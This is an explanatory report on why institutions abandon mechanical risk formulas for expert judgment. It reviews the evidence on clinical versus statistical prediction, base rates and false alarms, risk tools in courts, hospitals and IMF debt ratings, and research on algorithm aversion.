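# Why institutions abandon better-performing mechanical risk signals for expert judgment

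## What is a mechanical risk signal, and what counts as abandoning one?

A mechanical risk signal is a warning that a fixed, written rule produces from recorded data. The same data always give the same result, whoever applies the rule. Lenders use such signals to spot countries that may fail to pay their debts, courts use them to rate defendants awaiting trial, and hospitals use them to notice patients who are getting worse. Companies that build advanced AI use signals such as test scores to determine when stronger safeguards are needed. The alternative is expert judgment, where a person or group weighs the evidence without a fixed rule for combining it.

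Comparisons between formulas and expert judgment go back to at least 1928. That year, the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Burgess, who predicted how 3,000 offenders would fare on parole by counting 21 facts about each (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). In most studies since then, formulas have done as well as experts or better. Institutions that have a formula still often overrule it, reduce it to advice or drop it.

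The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use a simple rule to signal the risk from a low-income country's external debt. Their staff project four measures of that debt over ten years, first in a baseline forecast and then under assumed shocks. According to an IMF presentation (2026), the signal is low risk if no measure crosses its threshold, moderate if one crosses only under a shock, and high if one crosses in the baseline. Staff use plenty of judgment in making the forecasts, but the rule then determines the signal without any further judgment.

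### Combining data and gathering data

"Mechanical" describes only how the data are combined, however they were gathered. Grove and Meehl stress this because critics often assume that a formula can use only test scores and other hard numbers. An equation can also include a skilled clinician's rating or a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn". One early scale for predicting patients' response to electroshock therapy included a psychiatrist's view of whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale was still mechanical because the weight on each item was fixed in advance.

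*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) uses a more familiar case, the Apgar score for newborn babies. Someone looks at the baby and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, including heart rate and colour. This takes skill, but adding the points to get the score does not.

The distinction matters because people can be good at observing the features of a case but poor at combining them into a prediction. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book. Skilled readers of case files rated specific features of clients' first interviews, and a crude index built from those ratings correlated at 0.52 with the clients' later progress. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions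 had no validity and did not agree with one another. The sample was only 47 cases, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

Expert judgment can come from one person or from a panel of experts or officials who reach a rating by discussion or vote. Grove and Meehl count case conferences and committees as informal judgment, even when the meeting is orderly. Good written reasons don't make a judgment mechanical, and neither does a final vote, since each member has already combined the evidence in his or her head.

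Mixed procedures are harder to classify, and Meijer and colleagues describe two that look alike. Suppose a job candidate's four scores add up to 15. In one procedure, the interviewer also rates their overall impression of every candidate from 1 to 5, and the rule adds that rating as a fifth item, so a 3 brings the total to 18. The formula still determines the result, at least while the impression carries a modest weight. In the other procedure, the manager sees the 15 and changes the formula's result by adding two points for a skill that nobody had assessed.

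### Four ways a formula loses authority

Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 small dams and wants to know which will need emergency repairs in the coming year. Its rule gives points for age, seepage and an inspector's rating of the spillway. A score of six or more sets off an alarm, which requires the agency to send engineers within a month.

An **override** replaces the formula's rating in a single case. For example, one dam scores seven, but the district engineer, who visited last week, thinks the gauge is giving a false seepage reading and cancels the alarm. The rule still governs the other 999 dams. The IMF and the World Bank openly allow overrides in their debt framework. The framework's manual, the World Bank's *Guidance Note on the Bank-Fund LIC DSF* (2018), calls for sufficient evidence and a written explanation when staff override the mechanical signal.

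**Demotion** changes the rules to make the formula's result advisory. The dam agency still calculates the points every month, but an alarm no longer automatically sends anyone out. Instead, a panel of engineers considers it alongside photographs and letters from local mayors.

**Replacement** removes the formula and gives its task to people. The agency stops calculating points, and the panel meets each quarter to decide which dams worry it most.

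The remaining route is easier to miss because the formula appears to stay in force. An agency can **rewrite the threshold** when a case is about to cross it. Suppose the dam above the state capital has five points and the next inspection will add one. Closing it would be expensive and embarrassing, so the agency raises the alarm threshold from six points to eight. The new rule is still mechanical, but officials decided this dam's case themselves when they chose the new threshold.

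Not every change of threshold counts as abandoning a signal. Formulas lose accuracy as conditions change, and a responsible owner updates them. The IMF and World Bank's *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026), for example, proposes new external debt thresholds for all the countries at once, as part of a periodic review with re-estimated models and a public consultation. Whether a change counts as abandonment depends on when it came, what evidence supported it and whether the owner had a particular case in mind.

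Any of these four moves may be sensible. The district engineer, for example, may be right about the gauge. "Drift to judgment" refers only to a shift of authority from a formula to people without evidence that the people do better.

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

The dam agency's rule can be good and still annoy everyone who works with it. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 dams will need emergency repairs this year. The base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the harmful event occurs, is then 2 percent. The rule sets off alarms for 18 of those 20 dams and for 98 dams that turn out to be fine. Those 98 alarms are false positives, meaning that no harmful event follows them.

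| | Needs emergency repair | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. The false positive rate, the share of sound dams that set off an alarm, is 98 out of 980, or 10 percent. Even with these respectable rates, most of the alarms that engineers answer are false. Of 116 alarms, 18 are correct, or 15.5 percent, so about five trips in six are to sound dams.

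The cause is the sheer number of sound dams, which outnumber the failing ones by 49 to 1, so that even a small error rate among them swamps the true alarms. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the relation in a formula. Write π for the base rate and LR for the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false positive rate. Then

share of alarms that prove right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)).

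The dam rule has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9, and at a base rate of 2 percent the formula gives 1 / (1 + 49/9), the same 15.5 percent. For half the alarms to be correct, the ratio would have to be 49, so at the same hit rate the agency would have to cut its false alarms from 98 to 18. Pollanen estimates that the tools American courts use to predict violent re-arrest before trial have likelihood ratios between about 2 and 6, where base rates are 2 to 5 percent. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it does not change the order of the cases.

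Pollanen's bound applies to both human judgment and software. A panel that replaces the formula still faces 49 sound dams for every failing one, so most of its warnings will also be wrong unless its members can separate the two groups far better than the formula did. The errors may be harder to notice, since panels seldom keep a tally.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The dam rule classifies 900 of the 1,000 dams correctly, while a rule that never raised an alarm would classify 980 correctly and be useless. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, pointed out that a psychological test may produce no more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They complained that researchers at the time almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test did better. Comparing the two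 rows of the table is a better way to judge the dam rule. A dam with an alarm is nearly 70 times as likely to need emergency repairs as a dam without one.

Hospitals work with similar numbers. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) puts the base rate of serious deterioration on general wards at about 2 percent per patient-day. Even if a score had a 99 percent hit rate and a 1 percent false positive rate, only two out of three alarms would be correct. With a 4 percent false positive rate, only one in three would be. The paper also describes an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV on a highly accurate test. Her chance of being infected was only around 4 percent because so few people like her had the virus.

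Whether such a figure is acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that a diagnosis that is wrong more often than right is generally unacceptable, while an early warning may only send a nurse to check briefly on a patient. The dam agency makes between six and seven visits for each failing dam it finds, which is probably worthwhile. The same 15.5 percent would be much harder to justify if each alarm put a person in jail.

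People who receive alerts tend to tolerate fewer false alarms than the arithmetic would justify. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* (2026) reports a model whose alerts were right up to 21 percent of the time, more often than the dam rule's, yet calls that figure "worthless". *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020) cites studies in which 80 to 99 percent of hospital alarms were false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff who silence, disable or ignore them. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) explains that designers deliberately set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, and that the resulting false alarms can wear down trust, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. The effect is not uniform, since participants in the driving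 experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) ignored the more reliable warnings as well as the less reliable ones.

The debt framework shows the same pattern for countries. According to the IMF and World Bank's 2026 review, a high-risk rating has preceded every new case of debt distress since the current version came into use in 2018. Yet more than a third of the countries carry that rating in a given year, and distress has followed within two years only about 5 percent of the time. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been useful, since a warning that leads a government to avert a crisis is recorded as a mistake. Of the 16 high-risk countries whose problems lay within the next five years, 15 were carrying out reforms under an IMF programme.

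### What a true case requires

A large number of false alarms therefore doesn't show that a formula is bad, and an institution that stops following a formula hasn't necessarily given up a better method. Three conditions must be met before we can say that it has.

The formula needs a validated record, which means its past ratings have been checked against what later happened, on cases its builders did not use. Testing it on the cases used to build it makes it look more accurate than it is. The case-file index in Meehl's book, for example, correlated at 0.62 with progress in the sample that produced it, but at only 0.52 in new clients. For rare events, the record also has to include false alarms and the work they cause, as *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) urges for AI in clinical laboratories.

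Someone must also have compared the formula with expert judgment on the same cases, which is less common than one might expect and easy to get wrong. In Burgess's parole study, the prison psychiatrists left a sizable fraction of the offenders undecided, while the formula had to rate every one. Grove and Meehl excluded such comparisons from their review because an expert who may skip the hard cases has an unfair advantage. The formula and the experts must also be judged by the same measure. Romero-Brufau and colleagues imagine two hospital scores, one that catches 85 percent of deteriorating patients with 16 calls a day per 100 patients, and another that catches 70 percent with six calls. To say which is better, someone must decide how bad it is to miss a patient relative to making an unnecessary visit.

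Finally, the formula must have lost authority that it once had. Many of the best-known examples don't meet this condition. Grove and Meehl complained in 1996 that most professionals still relied on judgment after 66 years of evidence for formulas, and Meijer and colleagues found much the same in hiring and university admissions in 2020. Those professionals did not abandon the better method, because they had never adopted it. Hospital warning scores can be advisory from the start. Romero-Brufau and colleagues want them used as a backup to clinical judgment, so a doctor who disregards a score has not reduced its authority. The IMF and the World Bank have so far had no mechanical signal for whether a country's debt is sustainable at all, though their 2026 review proposes to introduce one.

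In other cases, a mechanical signal lost authority, but we can't compare its performance with that of the experts. IMF and World Bank staff do overrule their formula for the risk of debt distress, and the framework has years of recorded outcomes. But the 5 percent figure describes final ratings, made after staff had applied their judgment, so we can't tell from it whether the formula or the staff did better.

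## Do formulas predict better than experts, and under what conditions?

Formulas usually match or beat experts at predicting human behaviour, with an average advantage of 10 to 13 percent in the best-known reviews. That advantage mostly disappears in medical diagnosis, and for a long time the evidence about crime was weaker than people thought.

### The early comparisons

Burgess's parole tally of 1928 gave a prisoner one point for each favourable fact, such as having held a job. The computer scientist Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, against 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Recht also gives results for two prison psychiatrists who rated the men. When they predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, against 86 percent for the tally with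 a pass mark of ten points. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, against 51 percent for the tally. Grove and Meehl count three psychiatrists and describe them as slightly better than the tally at predicting success but markedly worse at predicting failure. On Recht's figures, most of the tally's advantage came from one psychiatrist's poor forecasts of failure.

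In 1943, Sarbin compared how well college counsellors and an equation predicted students' first-year grades. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, as well as personality and interest scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but the equation was better for men, explaining 8 percent more of the variance.

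The gap was much larger in Wittman's 1941 test of the electroshock scale, which combined 30 ratings of each patient. The scale was right for about 81 percent of the 343 patients, and the psychiatrists for about 45 percent. Among patients who went into remission, the figures were 90 and 52 percent, and among those who did not improve, they were 85 and 49 percent. Grove and Meehl suspect that the comparison favoured the psychiatrists, because the earlier forecasts probably influenced the staff who judged each patient's outcome.

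Meehl found about 20 comparisons of clinicians and formulas for his 1954 book. He scored one for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated and it should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the formula did as well or better. By 1989, when Dawes, Faust and Meehl summarised the literature in *Science*, many more studies had found similar results. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), an economics paper, notes that formulas did better even when clinicians had information that the formulas lacked. Dawes, Faust and Meehl attributed this to clinicians' poor grasp of the logic of prediction.

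### What the meta-analyses found

Grove and four colleagues looked for every English-language study since the 1920s that had compared formulas with experts at predicting health or human behaviour. They found 136 studies with 617 comparisons, covering outcomes from psychiatric diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. For each study, they took the median difference in accuracy and converted it to a common scale. They counted a study as a win for either method only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as a hit rate of 60 percent against 50.

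In results published in 2000 covering 136 studies, formulas predicted better than experts in 63, experts predicted better in 8, and the other 65 were roughly tied. (Grove and Meehl's advance report in 1996 gave these counts as 64, 8 and 64.) The average advantage for formulas was about 10 percent, according to a summary by Palo Alto University.

Nearly half of the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl would count the ties in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. That is fair when an institution is choosing between buying a formula and hiring experts, but less convincing for an agency like the one with the dams, which has to employ engineers anyway.

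The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and in none did they have less. The eight studies in which clinicians predicted better had no obvious feature in common, so Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to this extra information. Clinicians' experience and years of training made little difference to how their accuracy compared with the formula's. Formulas with statistically chosen weights did better than simple tallies like Burgess's. Clinicians did worse relative to the formula when they relied on interviews, which many institutions treat as the most revealing part of an assessment.

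Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006 with 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In their most stringent sample of 48 comparisons, formulas were 13 percent more accurate than clinicians. According to Recht, 52 percent of those comparisons favoured the formula, 38 percent were about even and 10 percent favoured the clinician. The formulas' advantage rose to 17 percent for violent or criminal behaviour. It shrank when clinicians knew the base rate, which suggests that part of their disadvantage is easy to remove. Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence for formulas "not overwhelming".

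### Predicting crime

Courts and prisons adopted risk formulas partly because of this literature. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) found nine systematic reviews that compared structured with unstructured predictions of offending. The reviews drew on 46 usable studies of unstructured judgment. Almost two-thirds of these studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had a high risk of bias. Only 12 compared an expert's judgment with a risk assessment tool on the same people.

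In 41 percent of the studies, the researchers inferred the expert's judgment from a legal decision, so a recommendation for release counted as a prediction that the person was safe. But the law may require a hospital to release a patient it considers risky, and a parole board may hold a man because his crime was notorious, even if it considers him safe.

Clinicians' false positives are also weak evidence that formulas predict better, because even a good formula can have the same error rate when the event is rare, as the dam example showed. Reviews in the 1970s and 1980s found that clinicians who predicted violence were wrong about two times in three, and *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* describes how this discredited their methods. That error rate shows only that violence is hard to predict.

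The same team later reviewed only studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*). The 31 studies covered 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. The result held across different populations and settings, and after the team allowed for risk of bias. This is stronger support for formulas in criminal justice than the earlier reviews offered.

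Evidence about judges in particular is still limited. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, lists more than 35 empirical studies of human judges but only seven that compare people with machines. Two of the seven show how much the result depends on the study's design. In 2018, Dressel and Farid gave lay people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants, and their predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Viljoen and colleagues point out that participants learned after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right. Practising clinicians seldom get such feedback. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment without feedback in 2020, the tools did significantly better than the people.

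### Diagnosis is different

The best evidence against a general rule that formulas predict better than experts comes from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies, with 46 comparisons, in which doctors and a formula assessed the same patients for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and throat infections. In 36 comparisons, the formula and the doctors missed a similar share of cases, although the formula raised fewer false alarms in nine of these. In eight, the formula missed more cases. In the remaining two, it missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms.

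Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences between doctors and formulas come from where each sets the threshold. Two large studies of patients with a suspected clot in the lung illustrate this. In one, with 7,940 patients, the doctors caught 69 percent of clots and correctly cleared 70 percent of the patients without one, and a formula called the Wells score did almost the same, with 68 and 72 percent. In the other, with 8,138 patients, the doctors caught 71 percent of clots and correctly cleared 69 percent of the patients without one. The PERC rule, a formula with a much lower threshold for suspecting a clot, caught 96 percent but correctly cleared only 25 percent.

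Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of these 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors had collected their data in a structured way, which may have helped them weigh it more as the formula did. Still, diagnosis plausibly suits experts better than parole decisions do. Doctors examine a condition that already exists, and a scan or blood test often shows within hours whether they were right, so they can learn from their mistakes. A parole board has to forecast years of someone's life and rarely learns the outcome.

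### Why scoring by averages favours a formula

Recht argues that the record since 1928 is unsurprising because Meehl's way of posing the question almost guarantees the result. Recht's argument depends on three conditions. The question must have few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. The information about each case must be machine-readable. And the forecasters must be willing to be scored on their average performance over many cases.

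Suppose the dam agency has 40 dams with identical records, and ten of them will need emergency repairs. Anyone who predicts from the record alone must make the same prediction for all 40. The best yes-or-no prediction is "no repair", which is right for 30 dams, or 75 percent. Now suppose an engineer predicts repairs for ten dams, which is the correct number, but picks them on a hunch that carries no information. On average, 2.5 of those ten will need repairs and 22.5 of the other 30 will not, so the engineer is right about 25 dams, or 62.5 percent.

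Predictions stated as probabilities work the same way. A common measure for them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The best forecast for each of the 40 dams is their actual rate, 0.25, which gives an average score of 0.1875. An engineer who forecasts 0 for a random half of the dams and 0.5 for the rest averages 0.25.

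Recht's general version divides all the cases into groups with identical records. Let x be a record, n(x) the number of cases that have it, and N the total number of cases. Let q(x) be the share of the group in which the event happened, p(x) the forecast for that group, and S the scoring rule. Then

average score = sum over all x of (n(x) / N) × [q(x) × S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) × S(p(x), 0)].

Each bracket contains the forecast for only one group, so a forecaster can choose the best p(x) for each group separately. The best choice depends only on the scoring rule and q(x), so a forecaster who knew all the rates could read the answers from a table. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

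Nobody knows q(x) until the outcomes are in, so a real formula has to estimate it from earlier cases, and there are rarely enough of them. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow more than two million different records, and he had 3,000 men. He could not estimate q(x) for each possible record, so he added up points instead, which is a crude shortcut. Recht's proof shows that no forecaster limited to the recorded data can beat the best possible rule. It does not show that the rule an institution has is close to the best one, or that it will beat a particular expert. Recht's claim that statistical prediction is "never worse" than clinical judgment goes further than his own figures, in which clinicians won between 6 and 10 percent of the comparisons, though some of those wins may be luck.

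### Tasks that break the conditions

Much of what institutions ask of experts doesn't meet these conditions. A formula can be used to predict whether a dam will need emergency repairs within a year, but not to determine why it is leaking or what to do about it, because nobody can list the possible answers beforehand. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

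Formulas seem to predict better than experts when everyone agrees in advance on what would count as a correct answer. The answer can take any number of values, as a price or the grades in Sarbin's study can. Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* describes a formula that accounts for 83 percent of the variance in the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines and predicts those prices better than expert tasters do.

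The second condition fails when a case has no useful record. A surgeon who meets an extremely rare disorder has no group of similar patients from which to calculate a rate. More often, the information exists but nobody has written it down, or half the entries are missing. This condition rules out fewer cases than it did in 1954 because language models can now read the free text in a patient's file.

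The condition about averages is the one people reject most often. A prisoner cares about his own hearing and little about the board's success rate, and Recht points out that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that the scoring leaves out. An institution can meet part of this objection by building its values into the score, for example by treating missing a dangerous dam above a city as 50 times as bad as missing one above a field. But it has to do so before the results are in, and some aims, such as giving a person a fair hearing, are not predictions.

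*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* adds that psychologists have compared predictions of illness but not the treatment decisions that follow. Suppose a treatment is worth its side effects once the risk of disease exceeds 10 percent. The best yes-or-no prediction is "no disease" for both a patient with a 5 percent risk and one with a 40 percent risk, but only the second should be treated. A formula can therefore make more accurate yes-or-no predictions than an expert and still be a poor guide to treatment.

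### Broken legs, private information and decay

Meehl himself raised the most famous objection to formulas. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for the injury, whereas any sensible person would put the chance of his going near zero.

Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but he wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word," in the sense that we can keep a record of how often experts are right when they make exceptions. If a clinician says that a case is different, we can check that record, and if the clinician has been right less often than the table, we should ignore the exception.

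When both kinds of error are equally bad, overruling a yes-or-no formula improves accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases overruled. Suppose a table predicts that Glotz will go to the cinema on each of 100 Fridays and is right on 90. A colleague overrules it on 16 of them. On four, Glotz has a broken leg and stays at home. On the other 12, the colleague has only heard that Glotz is tired or has visitors, and Glotz goes anyway on 11. The colleague corrects five of the table's errors but adds 11 new ones, and so is right on only 84 Fridays. A real broken leg is a good enough reason to overrule the table, but weaker reasons can feel just as compelling at the time.

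*Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* summarises a meta-analysis of 118 samples with more than 45,000 sexual offenders, in which clinicians who adjusted a formula's score tended to make it less accurate. This suggests that experts depart from a formula for weak reasons more often than for good ones. Results vary more in field data on judges and other officials.

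A broader version of the same objection is that experts often know things about a case that the formula leaves out, even if they are less dramatic than a broken leg. Sarbin's counsellors and most of the clinicians in the 136 studies had such extra information and still did not predict better than the formulas. If private information does predict the outcome, the institution can usually record it and add it to the formula. That takes time and enough cases to estimate its weight, so for a while the expert may be the only one able to use it.

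The most serious objection is decay, a formula's loss of accuracy as conditions change. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to prevent it, but Recht notes that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. He replies that an expert predicts no better than a formula if the future stops resembling the past, and that Meehl's rules require the formula to include any information about changed conditions that the expert receives. But this assumes that someone updates the formula, which doesn't happen when it is simply printed on a laminated card. An institution that has not checked its formula in ten years cannot assume that the results of these studies still apply to it.

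### Outcomes that nobody sees

An institution's records may not show whether its formula or its experts predict better, because its own decisions determine which outcomes it can observe. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Pennsylvania's parole board considers prisoners with maximum terms of two years or more once they have served half. The board can later find out how the people it released behaved, but not how the others would have behaved if released. Burgess had the same problem because all 3,000 men he studied had been paroled. Similarly, a bank can't find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

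Suppose a parole board interviews 200 prisoners with identical records and releases 100, of whom 20 reoffend. A formula built on these data gives everyone with that record a 20 percent risk. If the interviews revealed real differences in risk, and 60 of the 100 men kept in prison would have reoffended, the true rate for the whole group is 40 percent. A state that used the formula and released all 200 would then expect 40 men to reoffend, but 80 would. If the board instead chose its 100 men more or less arbitrarily, the formula would be right and the interviews would have been useless. The data are the same in both cases because they don't show what the men kept in prison would have done.

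Missing outcomes can also make a formula look worse than it is. If a board already refuses to release prisoners with high scores, everyone it releases has a low score, and researchers can see little of the formula's ability to distinguish high risk from low. They can partly solve this problem where a court randomly assigns cases to judges who differ in leniency. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained, and the behaviour of those people suggests how similar people who were detained might have behaved. This method reveals little about people whom every judge would detain.

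Alarms create the opposite difficulty, because a good one can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose the dam agency judged its alarms by whether the dam later failed. Of 100 dams with an alarm, 30 would fail if left alone, but engineers repair 24 of these in time. The agency would record six failures and 94 false alarms, so a signal that was right 30 percent of the time would appear to be right only 6 percent of the time. If the agency then updated the formula from these records, it would wrongly conclude that heavy seepage is fairly safe, because heavy seepage prompts the repairs that prevent failures. A panel whose warnings everyone ignored would look much more accurate by comparison, because no repairs would prevent the failures it predicted.

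The agency can avoid most of this by choosing an outcome that the response doesn't erase, such as whether the engineers find a fault that needs emergency repair. This is harder in a hospital, where a nurse who gives fluids early may never learn whether the patient would have collapsed without them. The hospital could run a new formula for some months without showing staff its alarms, then compare the alarms with what happens to the patients. This gives a clean measurement, but it withholds warnings that might have helped someone, so the hospital can justify it only while it doesn't know whether the formula works.

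## Why do people inside an organisation prefer judgment to a formula?

When an organisation can't tell from its records whether its formula or its experts predict better, its staff choose between them on other grounds. They may still prefer the experts even when the records clearly favour the formula. People lose trust in a formula after seeing it make mistakes, and they give up credit and control by following one. If something goes wrong, they may find it easier to defend having sided with colleagues. A panel also lets its members bargain over a rating and share responsibility for it. Experiments provide good evidence for the loss of trust and some evidence about credit and control. The explanations involving self-protection and panels rest mostly on reasoning about incentives.

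### Losing trust in a formula that errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. In most of the studies, participants first saw the accuracy of the model, of a human forecaster (usually themselves), of both, or of neither. They then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus.

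The model did better in every study. Human errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90 to 97 percent larger in forecasts about states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both the human and the model results, 83 percent saw the model do better. Even they bet on the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been chance.

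Seeing the model's errors lowered participants' confidence in it in all four of those studies, while seeing the human's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one. This may be partly because people expect too much. Participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and got two.

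Staff who work with a risk signal are much like the participants who watched the model. About five in six of the dam agency's alarms send engineers to a sound dam, and the engineers see the formula's mistake each time. Publishing a panel's mistakes beside the formula's would be fairer, but Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest it might not restore trust. Participants who saw both records still turned away from the model.

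The type of mistake also matters. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, report four experiments on errors that even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. Participants were more likely to avoid an algorithm after such an error than after an equally large one that was harder to spot. In two of the experiments, they avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm. People may therefore judge formulas and other people more similarly than the earlier studies implied.

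Formulas may still lose more trust, because they are probably more prone to this sort of mistake. A rule based on a gauge reading will raise an alarm about a reservoir that the agency drained last month. No engineer would do that, and everyone in the office will remember it. But an engineer who gives a dam's age slightly too much weight in every assessment may do far more damage without anyone noticing.

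### When people prefer the formula

People don't distrust formulas from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, told them that the answer might be 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some participants read that this advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The measure was how far people moved towards the advice:

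weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45 percent of the way toward it, compared with 30 percent for people who thought the same advice came from other participants. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move 45 percent of the way by changing the guess to 152.

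The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because Logg and colleagues measured trust before participants had seen the algorithm perform, while Dietvorst and colleagues found a drop in trust afterwards. An institution deciding whether to buy a formula is closer to the first situation. One that has used a formula for ten years has seen it make many errors, so the aversion studies are the better guide to why institutions abandon formulas.

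Logg and colleagues also found that people are less willing to choose a model over their own judgment than over someone else's. They gave 403 participants the airline task and had them choose, before making any estimates, whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent chose the model, compared with a smaller majority of 66 percent when the alternative was their own.

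Professionals trusted algorithmic advice less than lay people did. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in American national security, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups estimated a man's weight and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts with algorithmic advice were less accurate than those of the online participants.

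The accuracy result depends on only three events. For one of them, sanctions in response to a cyber attack, the advice gave a 12 percent chance and the event happened, so anyone who ignored the advice may have done better. The evidence that the professionals were reluctant to take advice is stronger than the evidence that this reluctance hurt their accuracy. Their reluctance also suggests that some apparent hostility to formulas is experts' confidence in their own judgment.

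Newer reviews agree that the setting matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI to humans, by a modest 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable and saw no need for a personal approach. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's examples of tasks where people favour AI include forecasting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from experiments with consumers and argue that resistance is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

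These reviews mostly cover choices that have little to do with official warnings. Still, they suggest that a parole score would plausibly meet more resistance than a dam score, because a prisoner's case seems to call for more personal attention than a spillway's.

### A little control restores use

If people abandon a formula because they can't correct its mistakes, letting them correct some should make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking people to predict high school students' percentile scores on a maths test. All the participants knew that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

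In the first study, which had 288 participants, one group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and using only their own. Only 32 percent chose the model. Among those who could adjust each of its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it. In another group, which could overrule the model completely but for only 10 of the 20 students, 73 percent chose it.

A second study varied how much people could adjust the model's predictions. When they could change nothing, 47 percent of participants chose to use the model. The share was 71 percent when they could adjust its predictions by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when the limit was 2. Two percentiles is small beside an average error of 17.5, so people seemed to want some say in the result but not necessarily much.

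The third study is the most useful for an institution that already has a formula. All 818 participants made ten predictions with an assigned method, learned how large their errors were, and then chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80 percent kept using the model in some form. The average errors in the second round, in percentiles, were as follows:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error |
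|---|---|
| The model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own predictions only | 24.5 |

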